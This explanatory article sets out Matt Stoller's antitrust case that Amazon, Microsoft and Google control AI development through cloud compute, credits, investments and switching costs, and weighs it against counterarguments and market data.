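# Matt Stoller on cloud computing concentration and control over AI development

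## Who Matt Stoller is, and why AI developers rent computing power

Matt Stoller is an American writer on monopoly and antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and mergers. He argues that a few large technology companies hold power over artificial intelligence because they own the data centres where other companies train and run their models. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out processing capacity through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and also build their own AI models.

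Stoller came to the subject through his work in Congress. During the financial crisis he worked for a member of the House Financial Services Committee and, according to FreightWaves' *Matt Stoller*, wrote a provision requiring an outside audit of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. He has also advised the Senate Budget Committee. His book *Goliath* recounts a hundred-year contest between monopoly power and democracy in the United States. He writes the newsletter BIG, which has hundreds of thousands of subscribers according to America's Why Project, a podcast on which he was a guest. He also hosts the podcast Organized Money with the journalist David Dayen.

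He is also director of research at the American Economic Liberties Project (AELP), a non-profit organisation that researches corporate concentration and campaigns for stricter antitrust enforcement. He held the post in 2024, and AELP's *Weekly Rewind* (2026) still listed him under that title in February 2026. AELP has operated independently since early 2020, and its executive director is Nidhi Hegde (AELP, *Economic Liberties Board of Directors Names Nidhi Hegde Executive Director*). Part of its money comes from the Omidyar Network, which the billionaire Pierre Omidyar funds, according to Wikipedia's *American Economic Liberties Project*.

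Much of AELP's work concerns ordinary trades such as groceries and health care. In October 2026 it responded to a federal settlement with Southern Glazer's, the largest American distributor of wine and spirits. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Applauds Mayor Mamdani's Power Act* (2026) recounts that the government had accused the distributor of charging small shops 12% to 67% more than big chains for identical bottles. The complaint was that a supplier with many dependent customers can favour some over others, and Stoller makes a similar one about technology companies.

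### Monopoly as private government

In *Matt Stoller Explains Monopolies*, the technology writer Ed Zitron's transcript of their August 2024 interview, Stoller defined monopoly as unified control of a recognised trade or service. He took the definition from Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice and critic of big business. Stoller sees monopoly as a political matter, though he said most people think of it as a commercial one. In his view, whoever controls a trade sets its prices and terms and decides who may buy and sell in it, so everyone who depends on that trade lives under "a private government". He cited a plumber who feared Google more than the state, because the state could fine him but Google could drop him from its maps and put him out of business.

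A company can have control in this sense without owning the whole market. Stoller's other main example was Walmart, which by his account had 8% or 9% of American retail spending when it told suppliers such as Levi Strauss to move production to China. The suppliers complied because they could not do without sales at Walmart. Stoller sets no firm threshold for monopoly here, which matters for cloud computing, where no company has a majority of sales.

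A monopoly is also not illegal merely because it exists. Stoller told Zitron that a company that invents a product will at first have the whole market for it, which is legal. It breaks the law when it uses that position to keep rivals out, for instance by forbidding distributors to carry a competing product. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google on this basis, finding that it had used contracts to shut rivals out of internet search. So when Stoller calls a company a private government, he is describing its power, and a court would still need evidence of how the company used that power.

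For some forty years, American courts and regulators have mostly asked a narrower question: whether a merger or business practice harms consumers, usually through higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Lawyers call this the consumer welfare standard. If two trucking firms merge, cut their costs and lower their rates, the merger looks good by that standard. Under Stoller's definition, we would still need to know who now decides whether a small shipper gets a truck, and on what terms.

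The narrower view came largely from the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers around the University of Chicago. Stoller, an opponent of the school, says they thought that only efficiency mattered and that concentrations of power did not. ProMarket, a publication based at the same university, describes the postwar Chicago School of Aaron Director and Milton Friedman as treating the free market as the greatest defence of political rights. By that account, the Chicago economists also worried about power, specifically the power of the state.

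Stoller attributes the rise of this view to bad ideas rather than to corporations seizing control, and he told Zitron that those ideas won in both parties. Their supporters included the Chicago School on the right and people on the left who liked planning by experts, thought small business backward and preferred to deal with large firms. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader pushed to deregulate the airlines because he believed the rules kept fares high, though Stoller says Nader later saw this as a mistake. When inflation struck in the 1970s, both camps blamed the regulations left over from the New Deal.

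One part of the legal change was the Consumer Goods Pricing Act of 1975, which ended producers' power to set a minimum retail price. Stoller argues that this let discount chains sell below cost until their rivals failed. He cites Walmart, whose sales he puts at $20 million to $30 million in 1970 and $1 billion in 1980. Congress never repealed the antitrust laws. Stoller described a 1980 document in which two economists expected this and advised the incoming Reagan administration to stop enforcing the ones it disliked. A wave of mergers followed.

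Stoller is an advocate, and this compressed history relies heavily on one statute, though Walmart also had an unusually good distribution system. He grants that some of the old rules needed replacing, such as those that stopped railways from closing unprofitable routes. To show the result, he said that about 75% of industries had become more concentrated over 20 to 25 years, which is directly relevant to his case. He also said that the number of public companies had fallen from around 9,000 in the 1990s to about 3,400, but this is less relevant because a company can leave the stock exchange without reducing competition in its industry.

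### How an AI developer gets compute

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. AI developers are companies that train these models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whether or not they own data centres. Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia is the largest designer of GPUs. A large model needs thousands of these chips, wired together closely enough to work on one job, in a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Asad Ramzanali's winter 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, describes data centres as warehouses of servers that draw hundreds of megawatts and use millions of gallons of water a day.

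Developers need computing power both to train a model and to run it. In training, the developer passes an enormous quantity of text and other data through the model, compares the model's predictions with the data, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference. Every question from a user requires a new calculation, so the need for computing power grows with the number of users and continues for as long as the model is in use.

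A cloud provider rents out computing capacity and storage. It can serve a developer at both stages, and it can also sell access to the developer's models. AWS has an inference service, Bedrock, through which its customers use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI and others. Amazon (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that Bedrock's volume of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, had grown nearly seventeenfold in a year.

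Few startups build their own data centres because they cannot raise the money that large technology companies spend on them. Microsoft put $45.2 billion into capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 and added 24 data centres, according to Lu (2026) in *微软最新财报出炉*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. About three quarters of the money went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, so much of this equipment will need replacing within years. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $51.4 billion in the same quarter, or 121% of the cash from its operations. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. A startup that rents computing power can start at once, pay as it goes and stop if its model fails.

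Stoller attributes the small number of cloud providers to how few companies have the money to build. He told Zitron that cloud computing is "a capital story" and that the industry may only have room for three or four big providers and some specialists, though he added that he had not studied the field extensively. In 2024, then, he did not attribute the cloud's concentration to misconduct, although he did attribute Google's hold on search to it.

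Cloud providers give startups credits for prepaid or free use of their own cloud, either as a promotion or as part of an investment. Amazon offers them through its AWS Activate programme. A young company with, say, $100,000 of these credits can do its early work without a cloud bill, provided it uses AWS.

In a compute-for-equity deal, the provider gets a stake in an AI developer or a share of its revenue, and the developer gets the provider's compute or commits to buy it. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, which is also an AWS customer. Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) reports $53.4 billion of pre-tax other income in the second quarter of 2026, primarily from its Anthropic investments. That was about three times AWS's operating profit for the quarter.

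Switching costs are the money, time and engineering work that a customer needs to move from one provider to another. The clearest example is the egress fee, which a provider charges when a customer transfers data out of its cloud. Ramzanali lists it among the practices that make leaving artificially expensive. The customer may also need to rewrite software built for the old provider's tools. Stoller made a related point to Zitron about phones. Shoppers can choose between Apple and Android, but switching is hard once they have bought a phone, so the seller gains power over them that it did not have before the purchase.

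The big providers are also vertically integrated, meaning that each owns several stages of production. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine, maps and phones. A developer that rents from Google is therefore the customer of a competitor. How much this matters depends on whether the cloud is a chokepoint, a stage of production that others must pass through and whose owner can therefore set terms for them. That depends partly on how many alternatives developers have.

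### Market shares and capital spending

Market share figures usually come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the firm's figures for the third quarter of 2026, when the world market was $168 billion, 55% more than a year earlier. The table lists them alongside each owner's planned capital spending for all of 2026.

| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Owner's planned capital spending, 2026 |
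|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% | $220 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% | about $170 billion |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% | $195–205 billion |

Together, the three have 61% of the market, about the same as a year earlier, although Google has gained on the other two. Alibaba and Oracle follow with 4% each. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, has 3%. Anthropic and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs, have 2% each. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

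These percentages cover all cloud services, including hospital records and airline booking systems as well as model training. Synergy Research Group's 2017 release, *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40%; Amazon Still Increases its Share*, defines the market as rented infrastructure, the software platforms that customers build on, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single client. GPU rental is one part of that total, and its revenue was growing by over 200% a year in late 2025, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*. The three companies' share of AI compute could be higher or lower than 61%.

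The shares also leave out the computing power a company uses itself. When Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, for example, it makes no sale. Meta plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 but does not appear among the leading cloud companies.

Capital spending captures some of this missing capacity, but it is also imprecise. Amazon, which spent $128 billion in 2025, plans to spend $220 billion, a figure its chief executive, Andy Jassy, confirmed to investors in October. Most of it will go into AI data centres, but it also covers robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Alphabet raised its plan to the present range in July, and S&P Global (2026) notes that the new capacity serves Google's search engine as well as its cloud customers. Microsoft lowered its figure from $175 billion in October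 because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Together the three plan to spend $585 billion to $595 billion in a single year.

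## Stoller's case that cloud ownership gives control over AI

Stoller has made this case piecemeal over several years, and his most direct comment on the AI deals is three sentences long. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Stoller welcomed the inquiry in the American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Hones in on Big Tech's Quasi-Mergers with AI Firms* (2024). He said that large technology firms knew they could not buy the top AI companies, so they were finding ways of "exerting influence without formally calling it an acquisition".

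The complaint makes sense in light of merger law. A company that wants to buy a large business must notify the government, which can sue to stop the purchase. A minority stake combined with a long supply contract can attract much less scrutiny, even if the smaller company then needs the larger one's consent for important decisions. Stoller defines monopoly as control of a trade, so whether the deal legally counts as a merger matters little to him.

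In his statement, Stoller does not mention cloud computing or explain how the influence works. Other writers supplied most of that reasoning, and some of them knew him. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), two law professors who proposed using antimonopoly tools to govern AI, thank Stoller for helpful conversations. They suggest that familiar worries about AI, such as bias and loss of privacy, may partly come from the structure of the market.

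### From quasi-mergers to "illegal monopolists"

Stoller was less critical of the cloud itself in August 2024, when he told Zitron that there were few providers because building was expensive. His criticism then was about the AI partnerships.

On 20 October 2025 a fault at AWS disrupted services from Netflix to Venmo. The essay *Amazon Web Services Had a Very Bad Day*, which is probably by Stoller although this is unconfirmed, uses the outage to introduce the term "corporate sludge", meaning the costs of a monopolised economy that appear on no company's balance sheet. AWS earned $39.8 billion on revenue of $107 billion in 2024, a margin of 37%. The essay argues that an ordinary supplier would take a financial hit after such a failure, but Amazon's share price held up while its customers bore the cost.

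The share price is weak evidence of market power on its own. Investors may have thought customers had no alternative, but they may also have simply expected a quick repair. Even a full day of free service would have cost AWS only about $300 million at its 2024 revenue.

In *The AI Bubble Everyone Wants To Pop*, Stoller and Dayen discussed the increasingly arcane financing behind the data centre boom with Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. The worry about a bubble is in tension with the cloud argument, because if the industry builds too many data centres, compute should get cheaper and developers should find it easier to bargain. But a crash could also bankrupt the smaller providers and leave the three largest with more of the market.

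In 2024 Stoller presented AI developers mainly as targets of Big Tech, but by September 2026 he was writing more about their own conduct. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), he accused AI executives of engineering a panic about human extinction while asking to set the rules for their industry. He described the developers as probably unprofitable and in fierce competition with each other and with cheaper Chinese models.

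Another essay that month contains Stoller's strongest language about the cloud companies. Belshaw (2026), in *Big Tech & AI*, quotes a long passage in which Stoller says that "the hyperscalers are illegal monopolists", using an industry term for companies with very large data centres. He goes on to list other alleged wrongs, including "financial chicanery" in how data centres are funded. He then turns to what he considers a more direct offence, OpenAI's bypassing of paywalls to collect text.

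Stoller asserts the monopoly charge in this passage without arguing for it. Federal judges have ruled that Google illegally monopolised search and parts of online advertising, but those rulings did not concern cloud computing. The term "hyperscalers" is also imprecise, since his podcast notes apply it to Meta, which is not a leading cloud provider. By Stoller's account of the law, a court would need evidence that the companies had used their position in the cloud to keep rivals out.

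Later in September, Dayen and Stoller (2026) devoted an episode of *Organized Money* to what AI companies really wanted from regulation and the companies' efforts to avoid legal liability. By then, the cloud argument was one part of a broader complaint about powerful companies and the law.

### How renting compute can lead to dependence

The argument starts from the developers' need for compute and the three providers' 61% share of the cloud market. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) gives a fuller version than Stoller does. As developers pursued ever larger models, they needed more compute, which led OpenAI and Anthropic to partner with cloud companies. Those companies can profit from the rising demand whichever model wins.

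DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seemed to challenge this reasoning in January 2025 when it released a model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower reported training cost. If good models need less compute, the companies that own the compute should have less power. The AI Now Institute replies that cutting-edge work still takes enormous amounts of compute. It also cites the view of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that cheaper AI would greatly increase its use. If the compute per query halved and the number of queries tripled, providers would sell 50% more compute. Nadella had a commercial interest in that forecast, though the cloud's 55% growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 is consistent with it.

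Cloud credits attract startups as customers before they have much to spend. Amazon said in June 2024 that it would commit $230 million to generative AI startups, with up to $1 million in credits for each company in its accelerator programme. A credit costs the provider less than its face value, because the provider pays only for the chips and electricity that the startup uses. Meanwhile, the startup builds its product with that provider's tools.

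Suppose a startup's credits run out when its bill has reached $50,000 a month. Another provider offers the same service for 10% less, saving $5,000 a month, but moving would cost $120,000 in fees and engineers' time, which would take two years to recover. If the startup has only enough money for 18 months, it will stay, and its provider can keep charging more than the competitor.

Free trials are common in business, and some companies could not afford to start without cloud credits. The harm depends on how hard it is to switch providers. A startup that uses standard software might move in a few weeks, while a developer that has tuned its code to one provider's chips might need far longer.

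The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly research group, developed the argument about switching in its report *Engineering the Cloud Commons*. As Zephyr Teachout summarised it in The Nation (2025), the big three use opaque pricing, charge customers different amounts for the same service and make leaving unnecessarily difficult. In a report covered by The American Prospect, Ramzanali lists switching costs among five causes of weak competition, along with concentration, vertical integration, opaque and unequal pricing, and "conglomerate effects", which arise when a company's power in one market helps it in another.

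An investment gives the provider a second source of income from the same customer. If the developer succeeds, the provider earns rent and its shares in the developer become more valuable. A revenue share also gives it a cut of the developer's sales. Amazon's gains on Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 show how large the income from an investment can be.

The FTC noted in January 2025 that the three providers also build rival models. A provider can learn a good deal from a customer's account. For instance, a sudden rise in a developer's use of compute could indicate that a product is selling well. The economist Cecilia Rikap argues more broadly in her book *The Rulers*, described in Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026), that the cloud companies sit at the centre of networks of startups, suppliers and research institutes. She says this position gives them a "panoptic" view of the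 digital economy and a one-way flow of knowledge.

A cloud company can have this control without owning a majority of the developer's shares. In an essay quoted in The Nation's *Silicon Landlords*, Myers West and two colleagues argued that Microsoft's computing power, data and market reach mattered more than its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board.

### Microsoft's deal with Anthropic in numbers

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of compute from Azure. Ramzanali points out that all three big cloud companies are now significant investors in Anthropic, and that Microsoft is also one of the largest investors in Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

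If both sides carry out the deal in full, Microsoft invests $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Microsoft $30 billion for compute. Anthropic has to get the other $25 billion from customers or other investors. Nvidia's investment could cover a third of the $30 billion, and some of that money may return to Nvidia because Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips to supply the compute.

Microsoft's $30 billion is revenue, and it must pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of that. At an operating margin of about 17%, it would make $5 billion in profit, enough to recover its investment and still own the shares. At AWS's 2024 margin of 37%, the profit would be about $11 billion. The actual margin could be well below that, since AI chips lose value quickly and large customers negotiate discounts.

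Both companies got more than money. Anthropic secured capacity that would have taken it years to build, and gained Microsoft's business customers as potential buyers of its Claude models. Microsoft gained a leading model to sell alongside OpenAI's. But if Anthropic failed, Microsoft could lose its investment and be left with data centres it had built for Anthropic.

The stake gives Microsoft little influence over Anthropic. Press reports valued Anthropic at about $350 billion at the time, so $5 billion would have bought around 1.4% of the company. Any control would have to come from the contract and Anthropic's need for computing capacity. Anthropic also rents capacity from Amazon and Google, which should limit what Microsoft can demand.

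Zitron's *Don't Look Up* cites estimates from analysts at Wells Fargo, Barclays and UBS that OpenAI and Anthropic provide 70% or more of the AI revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. UBS also expected the two developers' spending on compute to equal 48% of all Google Cloud revenue in 2027. Much of the providers' AI revenue therefore comes from companies they have invested in, and a provider that relies so heavily on two customers has reason to keep them happy.

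### The original partnerships

The earlier deals gave the cloud companies a stronger position. The table combines the starting terms in KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*, an online history of these deals, with the publicly reported totals in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

| Partnership | First deal | Cloud terms at the start | Investment reported by January 2025 |
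|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | July 2019 | Azure is OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | $13.75 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | February 2023 | Google Cloud supplies GPUs and Google's own AI chips | $2.55 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2023 | AWS is Anthropic's primary cloud provider | $8 billion |

Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for bringing products to market. Because Azure was its exclusive cloud provider, OpenAI could not turn to another cloud if Azure was expensive or short of chips. OpenAI later won the freedom to use other providers.

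Anthropic had two competing cloud companies as investors from 2023, so neither was its only source of compute. Palazzolo, Holmes and Heeter, in *Anthropic's Antitrust Advantage*, concluded that it was much more independent of its cloud shareholders than OpenAI was. Microsoft, for example, had access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4, the numbers the model learned in training. A company that has a model's weights can run it on its own machines, so this access would have given Microsoft some protection if the partnership broke down, although its contract would still limit what it could do with the model.

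*Your AI vendor is becoming your landlord* (Sora, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since increased its commitments, agreeing in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. Even if Amazon pays the full $25 billion, Anthropic will have to find at least three quarters of the AWS bill elsewhere. Anthropic still has other suppliers, but a ten-year commitment this large limits how much of its business it can move to them.

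### The FTC staff report

The best evidence about these contracts comes from the FTC inquiry that Stoller welcomed in 2024. The FTC can make companies answer questions about their business without accusing them of anything, and it used this power to obtain confidential documents from the five companies. They supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in January 2025.

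Several of those findings support Stoller's description of the deals as quasi-mergers. The cloud companies received significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, and the agreements left open the possibility of a full acquisition. To varying degrees, they also had exclusive or preferential treatment, consultation rights and the potential to influence a developer through board seats.

The contracts required the developers to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud. Staff called this "circular spending" and suggested that it could reduce the cloud companies' potential losses. For example, a provider that invests $1 billion and gets $700 million back in cloud payments has spent only $300 million in net cash, plus the cost of supplying the compute.

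The FTC also found that the cloud companies could obtain intellectual property, model performance data, and the developers' financial results. The agreements provided for joint work on chips and could let each company place engineers at the other. Developers received discounted compute in return and could reach new customers through the cloud companies' platforms.

This is good evidence that the cloud companies acquired ways of influencing the developers. The report provides less evidence about whether the companies used that influence to harm competition. Staff wrote that a provider might limit other developers' access to compute, that the contracts could make switching harder, and that providers may be able to use a partner's information to build competing products. They presented these as "areas to watch" and made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

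The study covered only the three partnerships in the table, and staff warned against applying its results to all deals between cloud companies and developers. Some terms appeared in only some contracts, and readers often cannot tell which developer accepted which condition because staff combined or anonymised confidential details. The documents also predate Microsoft's investment in Anthropic and the 2026 Amazon agreement.

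In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported the report only in part, and his fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. He emphasised AI's promise for innovation and economic growth. Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days later.

### Investments in smaller startups

The large partnerships are only a small part of the cloud companies' investing. In a 2025 study of investments by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Kim and Widder found thousands of deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars, often in little-known startups. The three companies invest about as often as the largest venture capital firms, and in similar amounts. *Big Cloud Is Building Power Via Pervasive Investments*, published by Tech Policy Press, presents the study's argument that regulators who concentrate on deals such as Microsoft's $14 billion investment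 in OpenAI miss how widely these companies have spread their money.

This matters for Stoller's case because a small startup has less bargaining power than OpenAI or Anthropic. It cannot easily make three suppliers compete for its business, and it may depend on one cloud company for funding, compute and access to customers. Accelerators can start that relationship very early, when a few hundred thousand dollars of credits may decide which cloud a company builds on.

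But a count of deals cannot show whether the startups suffered. Some might have failed without the money, and others might have chosen the same cloud anyway. To find harm, researchers would need to compare these startups with similar ones that raised money elsewhere, and check whether the cloud-backed ones paid more for compute, switched providers less often or avoided products that competed with their investor's.

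## The case that cloud providers do not control AI

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group sceptical of new antitrust rules, defended the cloud industry in 2023, when the FTC asked for comments on it. ICLE called competition among providers "intense" and argued that they compete with each other and with every company that could run its own servers. It cited estimates that the cloud accounted for only 7% to 12% of global IT spending. Google, itself a cloud provider, has listed ICLE among the policy groups it funds.

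ICLE's best evidence is on prices. Amazon charged 14 cents a month to store a gigabyte in November 2010 and 2.3 cents in May 2023. It also cites a study of AWS by the economists Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, who adjusted prices for improvements in quality. They found that the price of computing fell by about 5% a year from 2009 to 2013 and 10.5% a year from 2014 to 2016. The faster cuts began just as Microsoft started posting its cloud prices online, which suggests that Amazon was responding to a competitor.

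But AI developers mostly rent GPUs, and a report that ICLE cites found that GPU rental at AWS had not become cheaper since at least 2017. ICLE attributed this to a chip shortage. That may be right, but cheap storage is still weak evidence of competition in AI compute.

Concentration has fallen since ICLE wrote. Economists often measure it by adding up the squares of each company's percentage market share, so a market with one seller scores 10,000. Using Synergy's figures for early 2023, ICLE calculated a score of 2,462 if a single company had all the sales outside the top five, and 1,706 if 28 small companies shared them. The same calculation with Synergy's shares for the third quarter of 2026 gives 1,918 and 1,366. Since 2023, American merger guidelines have classed markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The true score for that quarter is probably lower, because many companies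 share the sales outside the top five. The figures still combine AI with ordinary business computing.

### Credits as discounts, investments as finance

On this view, cloud credits are simply a discount. A startup with $100,000 in credits has $100,000 more to spend on engineers, and it can ask a second provider to beat the offer. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer explain why such offers can be generous in their 2007 survey *Coordination and Lock-In*. Sellers who expect to profit from captive customers compete hard to sign them up, which gives customers some of that profit in advance. The economists thought this could work as well as ordinary competition, but that switching costs more often weaken competition and help established sellers.

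Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined the concern that smaller cloud providers could not match the credits on offer. In its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the CMA concluded that credits were not currently harming competition, but could if they grew.

The investments have a similar defence. Training a leading model costs more than most venture capital firms can provide, so without Microsoft's and Amazon's money Google might have faced fewer serious competitors in AI. Google has even funded one of these competitors, Anthropic, and owns 14% of it, according to the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026). The institute itself argues that these stakes discourage competition. The cloud companies could make the market for AI chips more competitive, it says, but doing so would threaten the AI companies in which they have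 invested billions.

We cannot know who else would have funded OpenAI in 2019 or Anthropic in 2023. Other investors did come later. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Amazon's first $8 billion was less than 6% of that. But the early money came when Anthropic had far fewer alternatives, so it mattered more than its share of the total suggests.

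### Whether developers can switch

OpenAI depends much less on Azure than it originally did. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute, keeping only the first chance to supply new capacity. It gave that up too in October, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Within a week, OpenAI had signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. It had already agreed to buy up to $22.4 billion of compute from CoreWeave and, as the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) reported, $300 billion from Oracle over five years. Companies outside the three largest clouds were therefore due to receive just over half of the money in these four contracts.

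Anthropic has also spread its purchases among several providers. The table combines its minimum payments to the three big clouds, from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026); the SpaceX figure, from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026); and the smaller contracts described by the analyst Nick Patience.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Conditions |
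|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | Due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Runs through 2029 |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | Depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find |
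| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may cancel because Lambda missed a deadline |

The three big clouds have 58% of this total, close to their share of the whole cloud market. Their share would rise to 70% if the Nscale and Lambda contracts both fell through. These percentages are rough, because some of the sums are minimums and others maximums, but they show how much Anthropic's independence depends on suppliers that may not deliver.

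Specialist clouds are fragile because they borrow heavily to buy chips. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield around 15%, a rate at which lenders see a serious risk of default. CoreWeave also relied on Microsoft, one of the companies it is supposed to challenge, for 62% of its revenue in 2024.

SpaceX has more money behind it, but it owns xAI, so Anthropic is again buying from a competitor when it rents from SpaceX. Their first contract, signed in May 2026, was for $1.25 billion a month, and either side could end it with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm Inter Capital. That lets Anthropic leave if it finds a cheaper option, but SpaceX could also take back the chips within three months if xAI needed them.

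Using several clouds takes a lot of engineering. Anthropic has built software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which Forlini reports took years of heavy investment. A small startup could not do the same. The CMA found that less than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year, and that even large customers who use several clouds tend to spend most of their money with one. ICLE cites a survey in which 70% of companies using the cloud had more than one provider. Both findings can be true, because a company can keep its email on one cloud and its database on another without being able to move either.

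ICLE would argue that replacing a large computer system was expensive long before the cloud existed. It points to Dropbox, which left AWS to build its own infrastructure. But Dropbox had a large and predictable need for storage. An AI developer that wants to leave its cloud provider must find thousands of scarce chips and the electricity to run them.

### Bargaining power after Anthropic's listing

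Anthropic has far more money than a startup that chooses its cloud provider for the free credits. It went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Even before the IPO, at the end of June, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash among non-bank companies, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

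The cloud companies cannot outvote Anthropic's founders either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects the majority of the board. Any control that Amazon or Google has over Anthropic would therefore come through supply contracts.

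Anthropic describes that dependence in its prospectus. The company warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to inform their own strategies, Forlini reports. FTC staff had raised much the same concerns in 2025. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not evidence that the cloud companies have done either.

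The payments are a firmer constraint. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud compute (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), while its own customers can often leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, those customers had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Using a broader count, Patience puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $895 billion, with $70 billion due within a year of the listing.

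Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, the next year's compute bill would consume all of its revenue. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale, and its revenue had more than tripled since the first quarter, but it has to keep growing quickly to afford the compute it has already ordered.

Anthropic can play Google off against Amazon before it signs these commitments, but afterward it cannot credibly threaten to take that business elsewhere, because it would still have to pay. However, Sean notes that Anthropic pays only as the provider delivers the capacity, so construction delays also delay the provider's payment.

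Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. In January 2026 it told investors that it had $625 billion of signed commercial contracts still to fulfil, and that about 45% of this, or roughly $280 billion, came from OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would probably rather renegotiate than be left with idle data centres. But OpenAI would have this leverage only if it were in serious trouble, and Microsoft could use the chips itself or rent them to someone else.

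Renting them out would be easy while compute is scarce. Patience cites a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. He says that spreading its purchases protects Anthropic, but that the large cloud companies still have "considerable say over its costs".

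Amazon, at least, has a reason not to charge Anthropic too much for cloud computing. Its $8 billion investment in the company was worth about $74 billion on paper in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If AWS charged Anthropic more, the value of that stake would fall, offsetting part of Amazon's gain.

Anthropic is trying to reduce its reliance on competitors by setting up its own data centres. Partners will find the sites and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Forlini also reports that Anthropic may receive infrastructure financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, as well as $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, two of the big cloud companies it is trying to depend on less.

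### Nvidia, electricity and capital

The cloud companies also have to buy from others, above all Nvidia. A chipmaker with more orders than chips can influence which clouds grow. According to Patience, Nvidia said in November 2026 that its support for specialist clouds would be "disciplined and selective" and would begin only once they had their own financing and working data centres. In July, Evans (2026) described Nvidia as setting a price floor for compute by supporting the market for capacity. If Nvidia can maintain that floor, developers will pay more whichever cloud they choose.

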